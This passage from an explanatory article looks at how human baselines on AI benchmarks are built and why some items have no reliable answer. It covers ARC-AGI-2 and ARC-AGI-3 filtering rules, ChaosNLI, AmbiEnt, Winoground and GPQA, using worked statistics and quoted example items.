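For a task that 30% of people can solve, this is 1 − 0.028 − 0.121, or about 85%.

| Share of people who can solve the task | All ten fail | At least one solves it | At least two solve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 65% | 26% |
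| 20% | 11% | 89% | 62% |
| 30% | 3% | 97% | 85% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% |

Suppose a designer writes 1,000 tasks that each have a 30% solve rate, gives each one to ten people, and keeps those that at least two people solve. About 850 will remain. The designer can truthfully report that people solved 100% of them under this rule, but a new person will still solve only 30%. If ten new people tried each of the 850 tasks, about 127 would fail the same rule. The 100% figure comes partly from the filter, like the perfect score of the annotators who discarded every geometry problem they had failed.

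### The 100% human panel

The foundation's leaderboard has listed a "human panel" beside the models, at 98% on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores measure different things, so they do not show that the second version is easier for people. The 98% is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. The 100% is the share of tasks that at least two people solved, and it could not have been lower because the foundation dropped tasks with fewer than two solvers.

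There are several other figures for human accuracy on ARC-AGI-2. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives 60% as the average for "typical humans off the street". An outside estimate for the 120 semi-private tasks, which the foundation uses to test commercial models, is about 53%. It is based on a chart showing an average of about 4.8 solvers per task and the foundation's statement that about nine or ten people tried each one.

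| Human figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| about 53% | Outside estimate of average accuracy on the semi-private tasks |
| 60% | Average in the forum post |
| 62% | Successful attempts in testing, including at tasks later dropped |
| 66% | Successful attempts at test grids after selection |
| 75% | Successful attempts after selection, averaged by task |
| 100% | Final tasks with at least two solvers |

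The 53% estimate depends heavily on the number of testers. Chollet and colleagues report 13,405 attempts at 1,848 grids, which is only 7.3 attempts per grid. Dividing 4.8 solvers by 7.3 gives 66%. For the final tasks, they give only a range of two to ten testers each, so either estimate could be closer for the semi-private set. The 66% and 75% averages may include the public training set, where the designers put tasks that most people found easy. Average accuracy on the tasks that models face is therefore probably between 50% and 70%.

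Whether models have overtaken people depends on which human score is used. In December 2025, a system from the startup Poetiq scored 75% on the public evaluation set. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) called this "well beyond human level performance", which is true if the human score is the average of around 60%. Models still hadn't matched the human panel's 100% in November 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%.

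The foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it wants puzzles that ordinary people can solve and machines cannot. It prefers the panel because, for that purpose, two ordinary solvers matter more than an average. Chollet and colleagues also found no clear relationship between success and a tester's occupation, technical experience or self-reported skill at puzzles, so the solvers were not just a few specialists.

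The testers' incentives also make the averages hard to interpret. Testers received $115 to $150 per session plus $5 for each task they solved, and they could attempt as many tasks as they had time for. This gave them good reason to skip hard puzzles and look for easier ones. Any view longer than five seconds counted as an attempt, so a puzzle skipped after ten seconds counted as a failure. The foundation's technical report on the next version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes a small group of testers under a similar payment scheme who abandoned difficult tasks and rapidly cycled through the rest. The researchers excluded those testers' sessions. The ARC-AGI-2 averages probably understate what patient people could do, though it is unclear by how much.

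The panel is still not a fair comparison for a single model, because it gets credit for a task if any two of its members succeed, while a model has to solve every task itself. Chollet and colleagues report that in the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries together solved 49%. They conclude from the 49% that many tasks were vulnerable to brute-force search. A panel made up of these entries would have scored 49% if one solver per task were enough, and 49% or less under the two-solver rule.

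### ARC-AGI-3: solving games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced static puzzles with 135 small turn-based games, called environments. Players see a grid and a few available actions, but not the rules or the goal. Each environment has several increasingly hard levels, and a player solves it by completing all of them.

The designers tested 486 people on 414 candidate environments. They kept an environment only if at least two of about ten people solved it on their first encounter, with a soft limit of 20 minutes. Environments that failed went back to their developers for revision and another chance to pass.

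ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public environments, which the designers made easier than the private ones. Adding up its table gives 145 solves in 342 plays, a success rate of 42%. Every environment had at least two solvers, and ARC Prize describes the benchmark as "100% solvable by humans". Yet in 15 of the 25, fewer than half of the players succeeded.

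| Environment | Plays | Solves | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| dc22 | 11 | 4 | 36% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

Many of the unsuccessful players got far. In bp35, the ten best players all completed at least six of the nine levels. They count as failures under the rule, but they had clearly worked out much of the game.

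Model scores also depend on the number of actions used, as ARC Prize explains in its scoring documentation. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ (h/a)^2\right)$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. The score for an environment cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In an environment with six levels, a player who completes only the first five can get at most 15/21, or 71%.

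The baseline $h$ was originally the second-lowest number of actions a tester needed to complete the level. The foundation later changed it to the median among testers who completed the level, explaining that a lucky early choice could make the old baseline unreasonably low. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115% because, it said, one weak level could pull down an otherwise excellent performance. The changes raised human and model scores by only about half a percentage point.

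Testers who never completed a level don't count towards its baseline, so the "median human" is better than the median tester. Four of eleven people completed the last level of dc22. With an even number of finishers, the foundation uses the slower of the middle two, so the baseline there is the third-best performance out of eleven. In bp35, only two of fourteen finished, so the new rule still selects the second-best performance.

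At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the four models on the official leaderboard, at 0.50%. The foundation presented this alongside its finding that people could solve 100% of the environments. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 called this "basically p-hacking", because the two numbers measure different things. The 100% is the share of environments that at least two people solved, while the models' scores measure one player's progress and efficiency. From the report's graphs, momom2 roughly estimated that an average person would score between 40% and 80% under the models' scoring rules.

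The public data support an estimate in that range. For five environments, each played by exactly ten people, the foundation lists how many levels each person completed. Applying the cap for incomplete games gives an average of at most 67%, before any deduction for wasted actions. The average over all 25 environments is probably lower, because 56% of plays in these five ended in success, compared with 42% overall. The critics are right that 100% overstates a typical person's score. But the mismatch explains little of the gap in March, because even an average person at 40% would have been far ahead of a model at 0.50%.

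### GPT-6 Astra and the newest scores

The gap closed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the model on the semi-private environments, 62.7% and 99.9%. The main difference between the two runs was the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and carries information from one turn to the next. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories.

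OpenAI had argued for these features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). With them, its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of cd82, where no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Human testers could remember what they had seen a minute earlier without relying on written notes, so the second harness is arguably closer to their conditions. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all run under the same conditions.

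In the second harness, at maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer actions per level. This is stronger evidence of surpassing people than an ARC-AGI-2 score above 60%, because the baseline includes only people who completed the level. The foundation says Astra exceeded human action efficiency on this benchmark but does not consider the model an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

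Three leading models from autumn 2026 now have scores on all three versions. The table combines figures from ARC Prize's *Results* with the standard-harness scores in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | ARC-AGI-3, best setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
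| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5% | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Systems that run offline on limited hardware have improved too. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in the foundation's annual ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24.03% in 2025. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen's winning entry scored 91.25% in 2026.

GPT-6.2 missed the equivalent of five tasks out of 120, so few ARC-AGI-2 tasks can have answer keys that careful reasoning doesn't reliably reach. Such keys had been one possible explanation for the low human averages. Tasks with two good answers could still be common, because the rules allow two attempts and a solver can try both.

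The foundation suspects that leading models have trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. One Gemini model used the benchmark's numerical color code in its reasoning, although neither ARC nor the code appeared in the prompt. Such training would make a high score weaker evidence of general reasoning ability. The score would still show that the answers in the key can be worked out, unless the private answers had leaked.

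The foundation's ARC-AGI-1 table for June to November 2026 lists ten entries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at exactly 98.5% and none higher. On a set of 100 tasks, that is equivalent to missing one and a half. If all ten entries missed the same tasks, those tasks are either exceptionally hard or faulty. The submitted grids could help to tell which. If models independently produced the same "wrong" grid, the designers would have good reason to recheck the answer key.

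## Why some items have no correct answer

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, describe three reasons a benchmark item can lack a reliably correct label. The annotator may have been careless. The guidelines may have been too vague to settle the answer. Or annotators may have understood the item in different but reasonable ways, which Bowman and Dahl call legitimate disagreement.

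People can legitimately disagree about whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most speakers of American English would probably say no, but some pedants and regulators have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. Items like this can make a model look superhuman because people report their own judgment, while a model can learn from labeled examples which answer annotators usually give, as BERT did with the Quora questions.

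The burrito item would also fit in the vague guidelines category, because adding one line about burritos to the guidelines would settle it. A more detailed list of causes makes it easier to decide what to do with an item.

### Seven causes, with an item for each

Five of the examples below come from two papers that collected many answers to the same items: *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) and *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The other two come from Winoground, a test of matching captions to images. The first four examples are natural language inference questions, with the labels "follows", "contradicts" and "neither".

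| Cause | Item | How people answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong key | A woman on a bench is wearing headphones. / She is listening to music. (Key: follows) | 93 neither, 7 follows |
| Missing information | John and Anna are married. / John and Anna are not a couple. | 5 neither, 4 contradicts |
| Two readings | I'm afraid the cat was hit by a car. / The cat was not hit by a car. | 7 neither, 2 contradicts |
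| Vague threshold | Nearly half of all Americans favor gun control. / Half of all Americans do. | 6 contradicts, 2 neither, 1 follows |
| Several acceptable options | Sadie was on a huge hike and managed to reach the peak. Which is the likelier link: she almost gave up midway, or she wanted to go to the top? | 58 almost gave up, 42 wanted to go to the top |
| No acceptable option | A Winoground caption that is not quite right for either of its two images | No count available |
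| Task shown differently to people | "The kid with the magnifying glass looks at them", shown with one image at a time | All ten accepted it for both images |

The headphones item does have a correct answer. It is "neither", because she might be listening to a podcast or to nothing. The answer key is wrong, and changing it fixes the item.

Switching the answer key to the majority's choice wouldn't fix the question about Sadie. The keyed answer was that she wanted to go to the top, but 58 of 100 people preferred the other explanation. If the designers switched the key, the 42 people who matched the old one would lose the point, even though their answer is sensible. The question about Ash's retaken test has the same problem.

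The label "neither" is meant for sentences that leave the matter open, but it doesn't resolve every case of missing information, because the inference task has never required strict proof. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) quotes an early definition that counts a sentence as following if a typical reader would infer that it is "most likely true". Two people who are married are most likely married to each other, so a reader can fairly say that "not a couple" contradicts the first sentence. Another reader can just as fairly choose "neither", because the first sentence doesn't say whom they married. The definition also doesn't specify how likely "most likely" is.

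The cat sentence has two meanings because "I'm afraid" can either express a worry about what may have happened or introduce bad news. By contrast, most people know what "half" means, but they disagree about how far a share can be from 50% before it is false to call it half.

When no option is acceptable, people have to choose the least bad one, and they may choose differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave their raters a "does not make sense" checkbox for such cases. A standard three-label test has no such box, so these cases look like ordinary disagreement in the data.

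### Splits that persist with fifty raters

When five annotators split three to two, two of them may have been careless, or the wider population may be evenly divided. Five labels are too few to tell which. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski therefore asked 50 people to rate each of 500 sentence pairs, 100 from each of five inference datasets. Raters moved a slider from −50 (the second sentence is definitely false) to 50 (definitely true).

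To remove careless raters, the researchers compared each person's ratings with those of everyone else who had rated the same pairs. They dropped 14 of the 509 workers because their ratings agreed unusually little with other people's, and another 37 because they had too few usable ratings. This kind of filter removes people who click at random but keeps someone who usually agrees with the others and sees a particular sentence differently. After filtering, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

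The researchers then asked how many peaks the ratings of each pair had. If there is one true answer and people make random errors, the ratings should form a single peak around it, perhaps a wide one if the item is hard, whereas two groups with different answers should produce two peaks. Adding peaks to a curve always lets it fit the same data more closely, so they set aside ten ratings for each pair, fitted both kinds of curve to the rest, and checked which one better predicted the ten.

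For most pairs, the curve fitted to the ratings had one peak. For about 99 pairs (20%), it had a second peak containing more than a fifth of the weight. The answer to one of these pairs depended on whether swatting something is necessarily forceful. Curves with several peaks generally predicted held-out ratings better, and random carelessness can't explain a second peak that reappears in those ratings.

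Bowman and Dahl slightly overstate this result when they cite it as showing that 20% of examples are significantly ambiguous. The original researchers took equal numbers of pairs from five very different datasets and balanced them by label, so 20% isn't the rate for any one benchmark. Two peaks can also lie within the range of a single label, if one group thinks a sentence is probably true and another is certain of it. If a fifth of people misread the same word, that would also produce a second peak.

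Giving people more context increased disagreement in a test by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski. They showed people 300 word pairs alone, within sentences, and with a full paragraph before the second sentence. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. In one case, people largely agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking, until they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal. Then one group decided that the picnicking sentence was false, and a smaller group still thought it could be true.

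Extra text can supply a missing fact, but it also gives people more to interpret. Some of the extra variance may come from fatigue, since a paragraph takes more effort to read. But fatigue should scatter the ratings rather than split them into groups, and the evidence for separate groups was also stronger with sentences than with single words, though it didn't increase significantly from sentences to paragraphs.

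### ChaosNLI: one hundred labels per item

Nie and colleagues went further and collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, creating a dataset they called ChaosNLI. The items came from the development sets of three benchmarks: SNLI, which is based on image captions; MNLI, which uses text from many genres, including fiction and telephone calls; and αNLI, which asks people to choose the better explanation of a short story. The researchers used the whole αNLI development set but took only the SNLI and MNLI items on which the original five annotators had split three to two.

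Researchers who study disagreement can't treat it as a sign of bad work, so Nie and colleagues tested workers on items with obvious answers. They found these items by collecting 50 labels for each candidate and keeping those with more than 95% agreement. Workers had to get five of them right before they could start, then practised on 10 to 12 more. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden check, and the system blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75% or who missed four in a row. For SNLI and MNLI, 39.9% of applicants failed the entry test and 14.1% were blocked later. Those who stayed reached about 92% accuracy on the obvious items.

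Some workers surely still rushed, since the median worker spent only 10 to 13 seconds on an item. To see whether the answers were repeatable, Nie and colleagues had new workers label 200 items from each set, again collecting 100 labels per item. The last two columns of the table give the share of these items on which the new majority matched the original key and the share on which it matched the first majority.

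| Source | Items relabeled | Majority differed from the old label | New workers matched the original key | New workers matched the first hundred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| αNLI | 1,532 | 10.64% | 88.5% | 97% |
| SNLI | 1,514 | 24.97% | 77.5% | 94% |
| MNLI | 1,599 | 31.77% | 66% | 86% |

The rates for SNLI and MNLI apply to items chosen because people had disagreed about them. In the full development sets of about 10,000 items each, the changed labels make up 3.78% of SNLI and 5.08% of MNLI. These figures are minimums, because the other items kept their old labels without a recheck. The true shares are probably not much higher, since in a pilot with 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed, people disagreed much less than they did on the split items.

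The majority label can change even if the original annotators were careful. If 60% of people favor one of two labels, most of a randomly chosen group of five will pick the other label 32% of the time. With 100 people, that happens only about 2% of the time. Many of the old labels on split items were therefore bound to change.

An item can count as changed even if the old key was not plainly wrong. The headphones item and the Sadie item both count as changed, but one split 93 to 7 and the other 58 to 42. On an SNLI item about whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", 50 people said it follows and 50 said it neither follows nor is contradicted. A larger group would probably not produce a meaningful majority on that item.

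The new workers' answers help separate these cases. On SNLI, their majority answer matched the first hundred's on 94% of items but the original key on only 77.5%, so the majority answers of 100 workers are much more repeatable than the original labels. On MNLI, however, the two groups had different majority answers on 28 of the 200 items (14%), so the "correct" answer to those items depends on which hundred people the designer hires.

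### AmbiEnt: rewriting the ambiguous sentence

Large panels can show that a split is real, but not why it exists. Liu and colleagues tested one explanation, ambiguity, by removing it. Their dataset, AmbiEnt, has 1,645 inference items, of which 35.2% are ambiguous enough to justify more than one label. Linguistics students labeled most of the items and wrote a clear version for each reading of the ambiguous ones. The researchers then checked and merged the students' work.

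Nine crowdworkers then annotated each ambiguous item in three steps. First, they chose a single label for the original item. Next, they saw the ambiguous sentence alone with three candidate interpretations and marked the ones it could have. Usually two of these were real readings, and the third was a distractor the researchers made by machine-translating the sentence into Yoruba and back. Finally, the workers labeled the item again with the ambiguous sentence replaced by each candidate in turn.

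Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.12 on the original items and 0.67 on the rewritten ones. On the original cat item, for example, seven workers chose "neither" and two chose "contradicts". When "I'm afraid" became "I'm worried", all nine chose "neither", and when it became "I'm sorry to share that", all nine chose "contradicts".

Workers disagreed less on the rewritten items. Carelessness or different views about cats and cars should have caused just as much disagreement there, so most of the original disagreement must have come from workers reading the same words differently. Workers could usually see the other reading too. On average, 93.7% of them accepted every genuine interpretation of a sentence, but the format made them pick one answer.

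The experiment probably overstates how easily disagreement can be removed. Workers had just seen the interpretations listed when they labeled the rewritten items, and the linguists had written each version to point to a particular label. The items were also selected for being ambiguous, so the rise in kappa can't be used to estimate how much of the disagreement on an ordinary benchmark comes from ambiguity. Some disagreement remained even at a kappa of 0.67. When the researchers changed "John and Anna are married" to say that both are married, seven workers chose "neither", but two thought it followed that John and Anna are not a couple.

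Still, rewording reduced disagreement even though Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's extra paragraphs had not. The rewrites changed only the words that people had disagreed about, while the extra paragraphs might not mention the disputed point.

### Winoground: captions that fit both images

Some items are clear but cannot be answered in the form people see them. The best-documented case is *Winoground*, which Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built to test whether models understand word order. Each of its 400 items has two images and two captions made of the same words, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The solver has to match each caption to its image.

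Models don't see the whole item. They get one caption $C$ and one image $I$ at a time and produce a score $s(C, I)$ for how well the two fit. An item counts towards the main measure, the group score, only if both correct pairs score higher than both incorrect ones:

$$\min\{s(C_0,I_0),\ s(C_1,I_1)\} > \max\{s(C_0,I_1),\ s(C_1,I_0)\}$$

With random scores, the two highest of the four will be the correct pairs one time in six, so chance is 16.7%.

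Crowdworkers also saw one caption and one image at a time and answered yes or no to "Does the caption match the image?" At least ten people judged each combination, and $s$ was the share who said yes. The human group score was 85.5%, which means people failed 58 of the 400 items. On the easier measures, they scored 89.5% for choosing the right caption for each image and 88.5% for choosing the right image for each caption.

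One item the workers failed has the captions "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" and "the kid looks at them with the magnifying glass". In one image, the child holds the magnifying glass at their side, and in the other, the child looks through it. All ten workers accepted the first caption for both images, and they were right to, because the child has a magnifying glass in both. This made the item impossible to pass, since a correct pair has to score higher than an incorrect one, and an incorrect pair had already scored 100%.

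In *Why is Winoground Hard?*, Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022) reviewed the whole dataset and tagged 46 items (11.5%) as having this problem. In each, at least one caption fits both images or doesn't quite fit either, and the right match becomes clear only when a solver sees both captions and both images together. One of the 46 involves the words "banana split". The other caption has to use the same words in a different order, so it presumably describes a split banana, which a banana split also contains.

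A truthful person who sees one image-caption pair at a time will fail such an item. If a caption fits both images, the person says yes twice, and the incorrect pair ties with or beats the correct ones. If it fits neither, the person says no twice, and a correct pair scores 0, which can't beat any other score. Shown both images and both captions at once, the same person could easily say which caption suits which image better. Models avoid the problem because their scores are graded. A model can give the magnifying-glass caption 0.93 for one image and 0.88 for the other.

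A group of people can still pass some of the 46 if one or two of the ten workers hesitate over the worse pair. Diwan and colleagues report scores by tag for three models but not for people, so the effect on the human score is uncertain. If people failed all 46, they got 342 of the other 354 right, or 96.6%. If they passed all 46, they scored only 83.6% on the rest. A score closer to 96.6% seems more likely. Thrush and colleagues report a human group score of just 41% on items that, like the magnifying-glass item, depend on non-literal meaning or on what a phrase most naturally attaches to. They expected human scores to be substantially higher if people could see the complete item or if many more people judged it.

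The ambiguous items don't account for the poor results of early models. The best model in the original study scored 14.5%, slightly below chance. Diwan and colleagues also tagged items that are difficult for other reasons, such as blurry details, strange images or awkward wording, which left 171 of the 400 items untagged. In *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025), the largest of three models scored 13.25% on all 400 items and 15.20% on the 171 with no obvious fault, which is still about chance.

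Newer models do far better. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports 62.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a small model with downloadable weights, and 66.0% when the model first identifies which relationships in the caption it can see in the image. *Test-Time Matching* (Zhu, Zhang and Tang, 2025) reports 69.75% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Zhu, Zhang and Tang used GPT-4.1 because GPT-5 did not provide the probabilities their method needs. Neither model's score is a good guide to what the best systems of late 2026 could score.

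Zhu and colleagues also report that GPT-4.1 surpassed people, with 91.38%, under a different scoring rule. Their rule gives credit if the correct matching has a higher total than the swapped one:

$$s(C_0,I_0) + s(C_1,I_1) > s(C_0,I_1) + s(C_1,I_0)$$

They argue that the original rule marks many correct matchings as wrong, which is a fair criticism for Winoground. But they compare the model's score under the new rule with the human score of 85.5% under the old one. The new rule would raise the human score too, because every item that passes the old rule also passes the new one, and the magnifying-glass item would now pass as well. On that item, workers gave the first caption 100% for both images, so it doesn't affect which matching scores higher. They preferred the right image for the second caption, so the correct matching wins.

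Chance accuracy also rises, from one in six to one in two, because two captions can be matched with two images in only two ways. Correcting for chance as kappa does brings both the model's 91.38% and the human 85.5% to about 83%. Under the rule used to score people, GPT-4.1 was still 16 points behind them.

### Who decides that an item is unsolvable

Someone who judges an item unsolvable, meaning that no amount of skill would help, may simply lack the skill to solve it. One Winoground item requires the solver to read the French words "chaud" (hot) and "froid" (cold) in the images. Someone who knows no French may think either caption could go with either image. A hundred such people would split about evenly, as a hundred people did over the parachute. The checks in ChaosNLI wouldn't reveal this problem, because they test workers' attention, not their knowledge. The problem is minor for sentences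 about headphones but much more serious for questions in chemistry or law.

Crowdworkers can also accept too many interpretations. In the AmbiEnt experiment, they accepted 46.7% of the distractors as possible meanings. Some of those distractors were probably fair paraphrases, since machine translation doesn't always distort a sentence, but others must have been readings that the sentence doesn't have. If researchers counted an item as ambiguous whenever workers accepted a second interpretation, they would overcount ambiguous items.

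Experts don't fully agree either. Four of the AmbiEnt researchers independently judged which labels applied to the same 50 items. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.65 for "follows" and 0.62 for "contradicts", but only 0.44 for "neither". For Winoground, one researcher assigned the tags, the others checked them, and they settled differences by discussion. This makes the list consistent but doesn't measure how often another team would have chosen the same 46 items.

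Researchers also disagree about what the categories should be. Nie and colleagues regard disagreement as a property of the population, so they consider a 58-to-42 split the right description of the Sadie item and think a good model should predict it. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) still uses their data to test models in this way. Liu and colleagues object to treating uncertainty about an item as "disagreement", because most of their annotators recognized both readings. They would list the readings and give each its own label.

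An older dispute is about how strict the task should be. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, some linguists wanted precise rules about which inferences count, while others wanted annotators to judge as they would in everyday life. Most inference datasets have followed the second approach, and many of their items are disputed only for that reason. Under strict logical rules, the correct answer to the item about John and Anna is "neither", because the sentence doesn't say whom they married. By that standard, four of the nine workers got it wrong.

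## How disputed items limit the highest meaningful score

Once designers have decided which items are unsolvable, they can calculate how much those items lower the best possible score. Let $u$ be the unsolvable share of the benchmark. A perfect solver gets every other item right and matches the key on the unsolvable ones at some rate $g$, so the solver's expected score is

$$S_{\max} = (1-u) + u\,g$$

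If 12% of the items are unsolvable and the solver has to guess among four options on each, the expected score is at most 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.25, or 91%. This is the benchmark's *human ceiling*, the highest score one could expect from careful, capable people when graded against its answer key. A solver can exceed it through luck or a sense of how the key's writers think, but not through better reasoning.

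The value of $g$ depends on what is wrong with the items. If two of the four options are equally defensible and the key lists one of them, a careful solver matches the key half the time. If the key is wrong, as on the item about the woman with headphones, a careful solver almost never matches it.

| Share of faulty items | Solver never matches the key on them | Matches a quarter | Matches half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
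| 5% | 95.0% | 96.3% | 97.5% |
| 12% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 94.0% |
| 26% | 74.0% | 80.5% | 87.0% |

These are expected scores, and a lucky solver can beat them. On a 100-item test with 12 unsolvable items, a perfect solver who guesses on those 12 will get at least six of them right about 5% of the time, for a score of 94 or more. If 20 such solvers guessed independently, at least one would have a two-in-three chance of scoring that high. The top entry on a long leaderboard can therefore exceed the ceiling by luck.

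### When the total score reverses the order

Unsolvable items can also change whether a person or a model scores higher. Suppose both take the benchmark with 12% unsolvable items, and the other 88% are *sound items*, which are neither disputed nor faulty.

| | Sound items | Unsolvable items | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person | 90% | 50% | 85.2% |
| Model | 92% | 25% | 84.0% |

The model scores 1.2 points lower than the person overall but 2 points higher on the sound items. The person might do better on the unsolvable items because people who share a background with those who wrote the answer key tend to find the same option natural. Sharing that background would raise the person's benchmark score without making their reasoning any better.

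If $a$ is a solver's accuracy on sound items, the gap between the person's total and the model's is

$$T_{\text{person}} - T_{\text{model}} = (1-u)(a_{\text{person}} - a_{\text{model}}) + u\,(g_{\text{person}} - g_{\text{model}})$$

In the example, the person gains 0.12 × 25 = 3 points over the model on the unsolvable items, while the model gains only 0.88 × 2 = 1.8 points over the person on the sound items. The model would need to lead by more than 3.4 points on the sound items to score higher overall.

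The error can also favor the model. A model trained on thousands of the benchmark's labels may learn which defensible answer the key usually marks correct, much as BERT learned what counts as a duplicate question on Quora. If it scored 88% on sound items and 75% on unsolvable ones, its total would be 86.4%. It would then appear to have overtaken the person despite scoring lower on the items that test reasoning.

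Two solvers' rates of matching the key on unsolvable items can differ by at most 100 points, so those items can shift the gap between their total scores by at most $u$, the share of items that are unsolvable. If 12% of items are unsolvable, a solver who leads by more than 12 points overall must also lead on the sound items. If both solvers match the key on between a quarter and a half of the unsolvable items, an overall lead of more than 3 points is enough to guarantee a lead on the sound items.

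Unsolvable items can most easily account for a gap between human and model scores when the gap is narrow. On RTE, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, the best model led people by 2.4 points. If the model matched the answer key on unsolvable items 25 percentage points more often than people did, about 10% of the items would have to be unsolvable to account for that lead. The gap on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch was too wide to explain this way.

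### The coin-toss model

Dividing items into sound and unsolvable is crude, since people can split 93 to 7 on one item and 58 to 42 on another. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) assume that the answer key records the majority view of a group of experts. They replace the division with $p$, the probability that any one expert gives the majority's answer. If three of five radiologists see an enlarged heart on an X-ray, the estimate of $p$ for that image is 0.6.

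A new expert with the same training then picks the majority's answer with probability $p$. Over $N$ independent items with the same $p$, the expert's expected accuracy is $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$.

At $p$ = 0.6 and 100 items, the expert should score about 60, with a standard error of 4.9 points. A score of 80 is about four standard errors higher, and Elangovan and colleagues put the probability of scoring at least that much at 0.000016, or about one in 60,000. At $p$ = 0.9, that probability is above 99%. Experts will therefore score low on a benchmark if they often disagree about its items, however good they are.

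A benchmark with many disputed items will also be poor at distinguishing experts from people who know nothing. Someone who guesses on yes/no items scores 50% on average. If an expert has probability $p$ of being marked correct on each item, the expert's average score is 40 points higher than the guesser's at $p$ = 0.9, 10 points higher at $p$ = 0.6 and the same at $p$ = 0.5. Small samples make the two even harder to tell apart. On ten items, the guesser has a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, and an expert at $p$ = 0.6 has only a 17% chance.

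Real benchmarks mix items with different levels of agreement, and the expected accuracy is then the average of $p$ over all of them. In MNLI's main development set, all five annotators agreed on 5,759 items, four agreed on 2,457 and three agreed on 1,599. The expected accuracy of one more annotator is

$$\frac{5759 \times 1 + 2457 \times 0.8 + 1599 \times 0.6}{9815} \approx 0.885$$

The ceiling formula is a special case of this average, in which $p$ is 1 on the sound items and $g$ on the rest.

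The model rests on the assumptions that the key is a majority label, that a new expert follows the majority at the same rate as the old ones, and that answers to different items don't influence each other. The researchers found that radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays roughly followed the prediction. But $p$ is hard to estimate from a handful of labels. If a population is evenly split between two answers, the majority among five people drawn from it will average 69%, yet a sixth person will match that majority only half the time. The 88.5% for MNLI is therefore somewhat too high. Elangovan and colleagues note that the estimate improves with more answers per item and can't be made from a single answer. They also warn against treating a tie-breaking expert's verdict as certain, since a different tie-breaker might have chosen the other label.

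The model covers only subjective judgments, and $p$ is set to 1 for questions with an objective answer. The restriction matters because experts also disagree on hard questions that have objective answers. If three of five chemists solve a difficult problem, the next chemist may have a 60% chance of solving it too, but a better chemist could solve every problem of that kind. The 60% is therefore an average score, and it would be a ceiling only if the question were subjective.

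### GPQA and the 74% ceiling

GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions on which experts often disagreed with the answer key, and it is hard to tell whether the experts were wrong or the questions were flawed. David Rein and colleagues paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write four-option questions that people couldn't answer just by searching the web. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that skilled people from other fields scored only 34%, even with web access and an average of more than 30 minutes spent per question.

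Two other experts in the same field also tried to answer each question. Before any filtering, these validators matched the key 65% of the time, so Rein reasons that up to 35% of the questions could contain mistakes. However, the designers read all of the validators' comments and found that in a quarter of the mismatches, the expert admitted or described a mistake of their own. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, so counting those cases as agreement raises the rate to 74% and leaves up to 26% of the questions in doubt.

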